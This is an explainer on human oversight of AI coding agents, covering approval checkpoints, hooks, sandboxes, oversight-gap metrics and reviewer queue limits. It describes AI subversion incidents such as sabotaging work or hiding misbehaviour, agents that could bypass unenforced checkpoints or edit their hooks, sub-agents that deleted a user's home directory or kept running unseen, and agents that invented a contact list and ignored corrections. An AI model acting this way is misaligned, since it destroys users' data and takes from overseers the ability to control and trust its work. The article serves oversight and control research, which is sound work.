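# Human Oversight and Checkpoints When AI Agents Build and Deploy Software

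## How does software reach its users, and where do people check it?

Human oversight of AI-built software is how people stay in charge of AI systems that write, test and release code. These systems, called coding agents, work by themselves, using tools to edit files, run commands and call other services. A company can run many agents at once, and the people responsible for the result then examine only part of the agents' work. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight this work needs and the oversight it gets. The main way to reduce the gap is the checkpoint, a point where work stops until a stated condition is met, such as a person's approval.

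Before coding agents existed, software teams developed checkpoints to catch one another's mistakes. Many of the checkpoints that now apply to agents are adapted from those. Knowing the route a code change takes when people do the work makes them easier to understand.

### A code change made by people

Most organisations take software through some version of six stages: planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. Traditionally a different role owns each stage, according to *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code. Product managers write requirements, architects design the software, engineers build it, and other teams verify, ship and monitor it. The pipeline is the part of this process that takes a code change from writing through testing and merging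 to production, the live systems and data that users depend on. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the automated part of the pipeline as a flow through stages such as build, test, package and deploy.

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers correct a delivery address after placing an order. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of files and their history. The version everyone builds on is called the main branch. In the workflow described by GitHub, a code-hosting platform, an engineer first creates a separate branch so that mistakes do not affect the main code. The engineer edits files on that branch and saves the changes as commits, which are labelled sets of changes that the team can later undo individually. The engineer then pushes the commits, which sends them to the shared repository. The engineer does all of this under their own account, which needs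 write access. Colleagues can read the commits after the push, but nobody else sees the commands and failed attempts that came before.

Next the engineer opens a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reviewer sees the description and discussion, the sequence of commits, automated test results, warnings from code scanners, and the diff, which shows what the change adds and removes. A status box shows which approvals are still missing.

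Machines and people then check the change in parallel. A server runs the automated tests using its own credential, a token that GitHub issues for each job. The token works only for that repository and expires when the job finishes. People can see whether the tests passed and open the log. Meanwhile, a second engineer reads the diff and comments on particular lines, and the author responds with further commits. Once the reviewer approves, one of the two merges the branch into main. Repository settings can block merges that lack the required approvals, which makes review a mandatory checkpoint.

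After the merge, most steps are automated. A build job turns the source code into a package that servers can run. In SecureWorld's summary of a NIST reference model, "release" means packaging the software and transferring it to production, and "deploy" means installing and configuring it. Many teams deploy first to staging, a copy of production used for testing.

A deployment job needs more powerful credentials than a test job because it has to log in to the cloud provider that hosts the shop. It can use the same stored password or key on every run, but if that leaks, it keeps working until somebody replaces it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes an alternative, a short-lived token that the provider issues. The person who authorises the release typically sees a version number and test results before the release, and a graph of errors in the live system afterwards.

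If the new version doesn't work properly, the team puts the previous version back into service, which is called a rollback. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* describes the traditional rollback as a written procedure that a person follows under pressure. CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous deployment, is the usual name for an automated pipeline. A rollback restores the software but not necessarily the data. If the faulty version overwrote customers' addresses, the old version will run with the wrong addresses until somebody restores the correct ones from a backup.

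The only formal checks along this route are a colleague's review, the merge, and the decision to release. But a person also typed every line and ran most of the commands, and noticed a good deal while doing so, though nobody called it oversight. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* points out that software governance has also always assumed a human at every decision point, with access controls that map to employees and audit trails that lead to someone who can explain the decision.

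### The same change made by agents

GitHub's *About agent management* defines AI agents as autonomous systems that evaluate their environment, make decisions and take actions to complete tasks. In software work, an action is one step an agent takes through a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or deploying code. To change the shop's address form, a coding agent might search the code, open a dozen files, edit a few, run the tests, read the errors and edit again, then submit the result as a single pull request.

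Agents often work in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can act without affecting outside systems. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, gets a temporary development environment for its task. GitHub writes that the agent can access only the repository it is working in and can push only to a single branch, never directly to main.

Sandboxes and checkpoints have different purposes. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, permission modes determine whether the agent asks before taking an action, and the sandbox determines what that action can reach. A well-sandboxed agent can therefore work for a long time without asking anyone, and its mistakes stay inside the sandbox until its code is merged or deployed.

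A team of agents could also make the address change. In this invented example, one engineer supervises eleven coding agents. One agent plans, eight write code, one tests and one releases.

| Who | Work | Credentials | What reaches the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Splits the request into eight tasks | Can read the repository, cannot change code | A written plan |
| Eight writing agents | Each edits one part of the code in its own sandbox | Each can push to its own branch only | Eight pull requests, each with a summary |
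| Testing agent | Tests each branch and reports failures | Can read branches and start test jobs | Test results and comments |
| Release agent | Deploys to staging and prepares the production release | Staging token; production only with the engineer's approval | A request to release, with results from staging |
| Engineer | Approves the plan, the merges and the production release | Own account, which no agent can use | Everything in this column, plus logs on request |

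Real teams are organized similarly and can be far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead agent divided work among 999 helpers. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access and its own branch, and submitted its work to main through merge requests (another name for pull requests). Unlike a web shop, the mathematical proof this team was writing has no customers and can be checked completely by a computer.

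The first step in the shop's pipeline arguably gives the engineer a better view than before. Anthropic recommends starting Claude Code in a mode where the agent can read the code but not change it, and the engineer corrects a written plan before any editing begins. When people did the work, that plan often stayed in one engineer's head, and reviewers first saw it in the finished diff.

From there, a person has less to do. The agent writes the code, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists creating branches, writing commit messages and pushing as automated steps. A person doesn't have to start the work either, because an administrator can set the agent to run on a schedule or whenever someone reports a problem.

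When GitHub's coding agent opens a pull request, automated workflows such as tests do not run by default until a person clicks a button, because the workflows may have access to secrets. Waiting for approval slows the work, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove the requirement.

Agents also take over much of the review. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends having reviewing agents check every pull request and rank their findings by severity. The agent that wrote the code then fixes the problems, and any failing tests, until the pull request needs only approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. The code owner is supposed to judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

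Vendors disagree about whether a person must still read the code itself. GitHub tells users of its agent to review and test everything before merging. Anthropic's *What changes and where to start* lists human review of every line as part of the traditional way of working, and reserves human review for regulated and critical code. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, says Anthropic applies this to its own software by sorting code by risk. It requires strict human approval for some codebases, he says, and elsewhere logs automated approvals and has people examine a sample. Both companies sell coding agents, and these sources are advice and self-description. They give a good idea of what a pipeline can look like, but are weak evidence of how the typical one runs.

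Under Anthropic's deployment guide, an agent can deploy freely to a development environment. For production, the agent prepares the release and a human release manager authorises it. Each environment has its own token, so a job that holds only the staging token cannot release to production. The agent can still run a rollback without asking, because the organisation approved the procedure in advance and rehearses it.

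Monitoring work also shifts from people to agents. Clinton writes that when an alert fires at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, traces the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it has no permission to deploy one.

How much the engineer can reconstruct later depends on how the team has configured its tools. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* warns that a version history may name a developer as the author of a commit without showing that the developer delegated the work, what instructions the agent received, or how much of the result anyone read. GitHub's agent records some of this information by listing itself as the author of its commits, naming the person who started the task as co-author, and linking each commit to a log of the session. The commit still doesn't show whether anybody opened the log or read the code.

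### Three ways to oversee an agent

A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or audit the record afterwards. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, Atlassian's guide for its work-tracking tool, calls these human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, respectively.

With **approval before action**, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or correct it. Atlassian recommends this for high-risk or irreversible work. Approvals vary in scope. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval before most file edits, commands and network requests, while a code owner's approval covers a whole pull request. The agent can't go ahead until the person responds, which prevents unapproved actions but delays the work when that person is busy or asleep.

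**Watching with the power to stop.** The agent acts on its own while a person monitors it in real time and can step in. Atlassian suggests this for repeatable, medium-risk work where mistakes are recoverable. If the person isn't paying attention, the agent carries on. This method works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and reaches the stop control before the action takes effect. An engineer running eight writing agents at once can't follow them all closely.

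**Auditing afterwards** means that people rely on logs and spot checks instead of monitoring the agent live. Atlassian reserves this for low-risk, reversible, well-bounded work. An audit cannot prevent the action it examines, but it can lead the team to roll that action back or correct a recurring problem in future work, provided the logs are complete and somebody reads them.

The phrase "on the loop" has more than one meaning. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses it for people who improve the specifications, quality checks and guidance that agents work with. If they dislike a piece of code, they change the set-up that produced it rather than the code itself. In Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding*, people on the loop steer using dashboards and escalated exceptions, and occasionally read a few pull requests closely.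 Neither definition requires a person who watches live and can stop an action in time. A company that describes its staff as "on the loop" could mean either of these or live supervision.

Approval before an action does not always involve a person either. In Claude Code's auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Martin's thousand agents had a similar setup, in which an automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran and a separate monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. These checks happen at the same points as human approval and audit, but people see the actions only if the system passes them on or somebody looks.

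Checkpoints also differ in whether the agent can bypass them. The shop's engineer can write "ask me before you deploy" into the release agent's instructions, but this works only as long as the agent follows them. An enforced checkpoint relies on a system that the agent cannot change. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* describes one way to build a checkpoint, using a hook, a small program that runs automatically when the agent attempts an action. The hook can pause the action until the person running the session confirms it, or block it until a release manager's approval is recorded. The checkpoint is enforced only if the agent cannot edit or switch off the hook. If the shop's deployment system itself rejects any production release without the engineer's recorded approval, the agent cannot release even if it misreads or ignores its instructions.

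## What is the oversight gap, and how can it be measured?

An enforced checkpoint can guarantee that the shop's engineer approves every production release, but not that the engineer knows what is in it. A useful definition of oversight has to cover both approval and understanding. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as the extent to which people understand a process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for instance by reviewing an agent's work for errors. It defines the oversight gap as oversight demand (the oversight the process needs) minus oversight achieved.

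Their paper is about AI research and development, where companies use AI to build better AI. Software work is a large part of that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that research and infrastructure code was the largest category of work for coding agents in the company's research organisation in January 2026. Most of the ideas therefore apply to an ordinary software pipeline, although a web shop doesn't face decisions such as whether to train a more dangerous model.

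### Demand, capacity and achievement

Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes the expertise people need to understand the work, and the staff time and monitoring tools they need to control it. Chan and colleagues stress that an organisation with this capacity may still forgo oversight to save money or out of negligence. The shop's engineer might be able to read eight pull requests in an afternoon but merge them unread because a deadline is close. A second engineer or a better dashboard would raise capacity immediately, but would narrow the gap only if somebody then examined more of the work.

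Agents can narrow or widen the gap. They free people from routine coding, they leave more detailed logs than people do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But they also produce more work to review, and engineers who write less code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. People may also spend the time that agents free up on further development instead of oversight.

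Demand for oversight is hard to determine because people disagree about how much is worth the money and delay. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking changes in demand instead of its absolute level. They also give no common unit for demand and achievement, so nobody can subtract one from the other. A company can instead collect evidence about each and judge whether the gap is widening.

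### Five meanings of "seen"

Suppose the shop's release agent runs a script in production that rewrites every stored customer address in a new format. If somebody later asks whether people saw this happen, the question could mean at least five things.

The weakest form of oversight is a log of the action. The log records the command and the time, so someone can investigate later, but perhaps nobody has opened it.

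Software may also have checked the action, through tests that passed or a monitoring model that found nothing suspicious. These checks cover only what they look for. The test data might not include any customers who live in flats, for example, so the tests would miss an error that affects only them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

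A person may have examined the script, meaning they opened and read it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human monitoring into having the right information available, detecting the relevant cues in it, and interpreting those cues correctly. An engineer who scrolls past the faulty line has the information but fails to detect the cue.

Understanding the script takes more than reading it. The engineer would have to know, for example, that the courier's system reads the old format and will print bad labels until somebody updates it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers found generated code hard to review and often relied on signs such as test results, which may not show how a change fits into the surrounding code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), all 33 interviewed participants agreed that they generally understand generated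 code less well than code they wrote themselves. But when they rated the code they had just produced in the experiment, the difference was slight, and around half reported none. Both results are self-reports, which may be quite different from participants' actual understanding.

Finally, somebody may have been able to stop the action, which is different from understanding it. An engineer who reads the log the next morning can understand the script perfectly, but the old addresses are already gone. A person can also press a stop button without knowing what is going on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats intervention as a separate process from monitoring, one that needs its own opportunity, capabilities and resources.

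A company that announces "full visibility" into its agents could mean any of these. Complete logs are fairly easy to keep, and a company can have them without anyone having examined or understood what the agents did.

### How much must the person understand?

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that a person in a given role must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. A person below this threshold still approves things but can no longer govern them.

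The threshold has three components. The person must be able to verify an output, which means finding what is wrong with it even when it looks plausible. They must also be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one of these can't make up for weakness in another, but they don't ask developers to memorise syntax or be able to do all the work by hand.

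For software engineering, they suggest checks that people complete without AI assistance. An engineer might walk through the code's invariants (conditions that must always hold), diagnose a deliberately inserted bug, explain the rationale for an extension before writing it, or trace the causes of an incident. One sign that a team has fallen below the threshold is that its engineers now debug by handing the problem back to the agent.

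Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. In routine work the AI compensates for what the person no longer knows, so the tests pass and nobody notices a problem. Then something unusual happens, and the person needs the knowledge they have lost. More reliable AI doesn't remove this risk, they argue, because rarer failures give people less practice. The mechanism is plausible, but theirs is a position paper, with no measurements of where the collapse occurs or whether it is sudden. It doesn't give a passing score either. Lin and colleagues deliberately keep the concept abstract and leave each field to fill in the details. For now the concept is more useful as a list of abilities to test than as a threshold.

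One interviewee in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) described a less demanding standard, "operational explainability", under which people need not read every line if they can diagnose and reconstruct the system on demand using logs, visualisations and other tools. Lin and colleagues don't require line-by-line reading either, but they do require that the person be able to reason without AI help. Relying on tools takes less effort and is closer to how engineers already work, but it fails when the tools are unavailable or when an AI model that explains the code makes the same mistake as the agent that wrote it.

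Either standard is hard to meet for somebody who approves agents' work all day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an effective approver has to keep in mind: the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions, and the unintended outcomes each decision might have. According to the paper, current interfaces are not designed to help approvers keep track of all this.

### Measures for a software pipeline

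Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, of which five bear directly on a software pipeline. The ratings are theirs.

| Measure | Part of the gap it informs | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| List of what agents may do, and with what approval | Demand | Moderate to high |
| Count of subversion incidents | Demand | Low to moderate |
| Researcher time spent on oversight | Achievement | Moderate |
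| Defects by level of review, with time to discovery | Achievement and demand | Low to moderate |
| Tests with planted problems | Capacity | Low to moderate |

A permission list is the easiest measure to produce, because any organisation that runs agents only has to write down what it has already decided they may do. If agents can take significant actions without review, demand for oversight may be higher. But the list describes only policy. In practice, managers may grant exceptions freely, and people may approve requests without looking at them. The list also leaves out reliability, although an agent that rarely makes mistakes arguably needs less oversight than an error-prone one with the same permissions.

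Subversion incidents are cases in which an AI system tried to undermine real work, such as by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. For each one, the company would record the severity, how it detected the attempt, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions, which is often hard to judge. Counting incidents also requires monitoring that is expensive to build, and the count omits any incidents that the monitoring misses. A low count may therefore reflect good behaviour or poor detection, and the count can rise because detection improved.

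Chan and colleagues suggest measuring the time people spend on oversight with software that sorts a researcher's on-screen activity into categories such as writing code and reviewing AI outputs. If the shop's engineer spends two hours reviewing eight pull requests, each gets fifteen minutes. If the agents start submitting twenty-four and the engineer still spends two hours, each gets five. The software would show this drop in review time before any defect appeared. However, time is a poor measure of concentration, and the software misses any thinking people do away from the screen. Employees may also object to the surveillance.

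Chan and colleagues describe only the defect measure as tracking the gap directly, and they expect it to take companies the most effort. A company picks a random sample of AI-generated outputs, such as pull requests. For each output, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, between review and production, or in production. It then reports the defect rate and the time to discovery for each level of severity.

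The results can mislead in several ways. "Human review" might mean a glance or a detailed audit, and many changes mix human and AI work. Later tests may be better at catching the kinds of mistakes people make than the kinds agents make. Teams also tend to review their riskiest changes most carefully, so heavily reviewed code could show more defects than lightly reviewed code even if the review works well. Measures of time to discovery make recent work look better than it is, because defects that take three months to find cannot yet have turned up in last week's changes. Comparing old and new changes at the same age avoids this problem.

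Because nobody knows how many real problems exist, some tests of oversight use planted ones. In Chan and colleagues' version, a company instructs an AI system to subvert the work inside a sandboxed copy of its research environment, then reports the percentage of subversive actions that its oversight systems detect. This controlled experiment measures what the oversight could catch, but provides little evidence of what it catches in routine work. It also doesn't show whether agents would misbehave without the instruction, and a sandbox never quite matches the real pipeline. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that the test as described emphasises automated oversight and does not examine what the people involved understand.

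Human overseers can be tested too. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, contrasts two ways of checking that human oversight works. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and has a stop button. The other is a study in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers see whether they notice faulty outputs and step in. The checklist is much cheaper, but it mostly establishes the capacity for oversight.

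Small tests give imprecise detection rates. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted bugs, a standard 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Even a rough rate helps interpret incident counts. A team that catches 80% of planted problems and has logged four real ones might guess that there were five in total. That guess assumes real problems are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is doubtful if the system that caused them is trying to hide them.

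### One day in numbers

None of these metrics directly gives the share of work that a person examined. Bodkin and colleagues use a simple version, the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a human other than the author. The same idea works for individual actions, with the extra condition that the examination came before the action took effect:

*Review coverage = actions a person examined before they took effect ÷ all actions*

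This ratio treats a harmless file search and a change to the customer database as equals. To correct that, give each action a weight for the harm it could do if it were wrong and nobody stopped it:

*Weighted coverage = total potential harm of the examined actions ÷ total potential harm of all actions*

The third ratio uses the discovery stages from Chan and colleagues' defect measure:

*Escaped-defect share = defects found after the review stage ÷ all defects found*

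This example uses invented figures for one Tuesday at the shop. The eleven agents take 400 actions in total, and the team measures potential harm in hours of repair work. The engineer spends the morning answering permission requests from the writing agents and reads five of the eight pull requests. Late in the day, the engineer approves the production release and the address script without opening either. In the last column, which shows an alternative for the same day, the agents work in their sandboxes without asking permission, and the engineer reads all eight pull requests, the release and the script.

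| Kind of action | Number | Potential harm of each (hours) | Examined on the actual day | Examined under the other plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits and commands in sandboxes | 380 | 0.1 | 110 | 0 |
| Deployments to staging | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Merges into main | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Production release | 1 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Script that rewrites addresses | 1 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 200 for all actions | 120 | 10 |

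On the actual day, review coverage is 120 ÷ 400, or 30%. The examined actions carry 11 + 5 + 20 = 36 hours of potential harm, so weighted coverage is 36 ÷ 200, or 18%. Under the other plan, review coverage drops to 10 ÷ 400, or 2.5%, while weighted coverage rises to 152 ÷ 200, or 76%. A manager who set a target for review coverage would reward the engineer for the worse plan. The manager would not find the problem in the approval records either, because a person approved both production actions.

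Weighted coverage depends on estimates of harm. If the team decides that a faulty address script would take 8 hours to repair instead of 80, weighted coverage on the actual day rises from 18% to 28%, even though no one has reviewed any more work. The weights should therefore be fixed in advance by someone who is not accountable for the result. The team must also avoid counting the same harm twice. A bad edit in a sandbox gets a low weight here because most of its potential harm arises at the merge, and the table already includes that harm there.

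A high average can hide a single dangerous omission. Under the other plan, the unexamined 24% consists of 390 small actions, but in a different week it could be one unread script with 48 hours of potential harm. Reporting the most harmful unexamined action alongside the percentage would show the difference.

For the escaped-defect share, suppose the engineer found four defects while reading pull requests on the actual day, and one more was found on staging before the release. That evening, the share is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Over the next sixty days, customers and monitoring tools reveal another five defects, which raises the share for that same day to 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. It could rise again, because the formula leaves out defects that nobody has found yet.

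The 60% also combines defects in code that nobody read with defects that the engineer missed while reading. Suppose four of the six escaped defects were in the three pull requests that nobody read, and two were in the five that the engineer did read. Of the six known defects in the code they read, the engineer then caught four and missed two, or 33%. Reading more pull requests would help with the four defects in unread code, but the engineer would need to review better to catch the other two.

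### How large a gap is too large?

The shop cannot use these formulas to determine whether 76% is enough. Bodkin and colleagues object that Chan and colleagues' metrics, and others like them, have no clear threshold for when automation has become too risky. Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, includes one on how well people and systems oversee the actions of the company's agents. But Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which its figures would trigger limits.

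For some figures, it isn't clear whether higher is better. OpenAI reports that over a six-month period, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That could mean researchers were following the work closely, or that the agents kept getting stuck. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention rate doesn't distinguish people who understand the generated code from people who only react to its output.

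Writing down a threshold helps, but people can still disagree about whether a company has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders may also be unable to check the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The same problem would affect most of Chan and colleagues' metrics, since the companies would collect the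 data.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which development of a piece of work stops if the people responsible can't show that they understand it. This rule is definite, but the auditors still have to judge how much understanding is enough.

The objection seems right about any universal number. How much risk is acceptable depends on what could go wrong and what people are willing to give up to prevent it, and better measurement won't settle that. The objection is weaker against limits an organisation sets for itself on particular kinds of action. The shop could decide that no script may change customer data in production until an engineer has read it. Coverage of those scripts would then have to be 100%, and the Tuesday in the example would not meet that requirement, whatever the size of the overall gap.

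The shop could also respond to trends, for example by running fewer agents or adding a reviewer if the escaped-defect share rises for several months with no change in how the team counts defects. Chan and colleagues caution that many of their metrics lag behind events, so by the time a trend looks worrying there may be much less room to act. A limit on unread production scripts avoids this delay because the shop can check it before each script runs.

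## Why does adding agents leave more actions unseen?

Suppose the shop's engineer spends all day examining what the agents do. At about a minute and a half per action, the engineer can examine 300 actions in eight hours. One busy coding agent might take 500 actions in that time. The engineer can then examine at most 60% of them, so at least 40% go unseen, meaning that no person examines them.

More generally, let C be the number of actions people can examine in a day, N the number of agents, and a the number of actions each agent takes. The agents take N × a actions in total and people examine at most C of them, so:

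*Unseen share = 1 − C ÷ (N × a)*

This applies only once the agents together take more than C actions, because below that point people have time to examine everything. The eleven agents in the earlier Tuesday example took only 400 actions in total, but if each took 500, the engineer would see very little of their work.

| Agents | Actions a day | Unseen actions | Unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 40% |
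| 2 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 11 | 5,500 | 5,200 | 95% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 49,700 | 99.4% |

After the first agent, each new one adds 500 unseen actions, because the engineer's day is already full. To get back to 40% with eleven agents, the shop would need eleven engineers who did nothing but review. A single engineer who tried to look at all 5,500 actions would have about five seconds for each. The share of actions that goes unseen depends on the number of actions per reviewer, so doubling an agent's speed has the same effect as adding a second agent.

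These percentages are a best case. They assume the engineer never takes a break, and they count an action as seen even if the engineer misunderstood it.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

The engineer doesn't necessarily choose the number of agents. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five that can start sub-agents, additional agents that each handle part of a task. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, the language model decides when to start a sub-agent and what to assign it. If each of the shop's eleven agents started four sub-agents that worked at the same rate, there would be 55 agents, and the unseen share would rise from 95% to 99%.

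*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build agents for software engineering (SE). One described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents ran out of context space, which limits how much text a model can take into account at once, and lost their instructions. They then deleted the user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files.

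Sub-agents can also keep running, out of people's sight, after their supervising agent has stopped. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this problem and recommends that shutting down an agent also shut down its sub-agents, and that agents have time limits. It also recommends that the platform cap how many can run at once, so the engineer at least knows how large N can get.

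Delegation also makes the work harder to follow. If agent A delegates a task to agent B, and B delegates part of it to agent C, A may have no way to monitor C directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that A instead monitor how well B monitors C. An engineer at the top of such a chain is in A's position and depends on what B reports.

The engineer often sees a summary of the agents' work. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports resolving a merge conflict (two changes that clash) by keeping the newer version. The same wording could be a true report or a gloss that discourages further questions. With several layers of agents, each summary relies on the one below, so errors accumulate unnoticed. If, hypothetically, each summary kept 90% of what the engineer needed to know, about 73% would be left after three summaries.

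Agents can also pass on work without sending a message, through shared files or, as in the experiment Martin describes, a shared database. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. A second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Those models are now old and the task wasn't software development, but coding agents constantly rely on shared files.

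Even when every agent keeps a log, the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across several logs. Reid and colleagues suggest a standard hand-off form that shows a human reader which agent is delegating to which, for what purpose and with what background. There could be a great many of these forms to read, because if any agent can contact any other, 11 agents form 55 possible pairs and 100 form 4,950. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes it as plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone knows how to make them go well.

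### One pull request, hundreds of actions

Engineers mostly review pull requests instead of individual actions. If each of the shop's eight writing agents takes 500 actions and submits one pull request, an engineer who reads all eight has reviewed every proposed change but has seen only the end result of 4,000 actions. The diffs wouldn't show whether an agent had contacted an outside service or deleted and rebuilt a test database.

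The diff also leaves out code that the agent wrote and abandoned. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents produced survived into commits. Much of the rest was presumably false starts that nobody needs to read. But if the agent ran a script before discarding it, the script may already have changed something. Users in that study also pushed back on the agent in 44% of turns, so people who work alongside an agent may notice a lot that a later reviewer can't.

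### Queues in front of the reviewer

With a mandatory checkpoint, work that exceeds the reviewer's capacity has to wait. The length of the wait depends on the reviewer's load, which is the amount of review work that arrives divided by the amount the reviewer can do. In the simplest model there is one reviewer, work arrives at random, and review times vary widely (technically, they follow an exponential distribution). The average wait before a review starts is then:

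*Average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time*

Suppose the shop's engineer takes an average of 30 minutes to review a pull request, and so can review 16 in an eight-hour day.

| Pull requests a day | Load | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 14 | 88% | 3.5 |
| 15 | 94% | 7.5 |
| 16 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from fourteen pull requests to fifteen adds half an hour of work but more than doubles the wait, because pull requests arrive unevenly. The engineer can't use a quiet morning to review work that arrives in the afternoon and, with almost no spare time, needs days to clear each burst.

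Adding reviewers shortens waits, but waits still rise steeply as the reviewers get close to fully busy. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, concludes that an organisation can't decide which actions need approval without also deciding how many people will be available to give it. It treats "human in the loop" as something to measure. If the average wait is longer than the period in which an action can be easily undone, the human response comes too late.

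Reviewing AI work can lengthen the queue even when it takes less human time on average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows this with a more general formula, which multiplies the one above by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c² measures how much the time per task varies (the variance divided by the square of the mean). In the paper's illustration, doing a task by hand takes an hour, with little variation. Reviewing an AI's version takes half an hour, but 15% of the time an error gets through and later needs a long repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes.

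At five tasks every ten hours, Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The wait is longer with AI because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. At nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI, because the manual team is so close to overload that saving nine minutes per task matters more than the extra variation. They chose these task times to illustrate the effect and did not measure them in a real team.

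A long queue also encourages people to approve work unread. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that this can be a rational response to the delay that each review causes. In their model, a reviewer checks a draft only if the chance that it contains an error seems higher than a threshold:

*Threshold = cost of reviewer time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)*

When the review queue is congested, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a draft needs a higher chance of error to be worth checking. In one example, drafts become riskier on average, the queue gets more congested, and this threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would previously have checked a draft with a 20% chance of an error, but now lets it through. Fatigue makes this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads each one with a reviewer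 who gets five hundred and keeps clicking "approve". The extra actions then still go through unseen, but with an approval on record.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues instead that mandatory human review becomes a formality because agents write faster than people can read, and that independent agents should take over reviewing all but the risky or uncertain cases. The paper offers no new measurements, and the queueing problem is an equally good reason to run fewer agents.

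### What software teams report

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines of code to 10,000 or 20,000. "People have started to give up," the interviewee said. Reading 20,000 lines in a 40-hour week would mean reading 500 lines an hour and doing nothing else. Another interviewee said pull requests were piling up because colleagues were producing work quickly but not reviewing all of it. In a third interviewee's organisation, AI-generated code went from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase.

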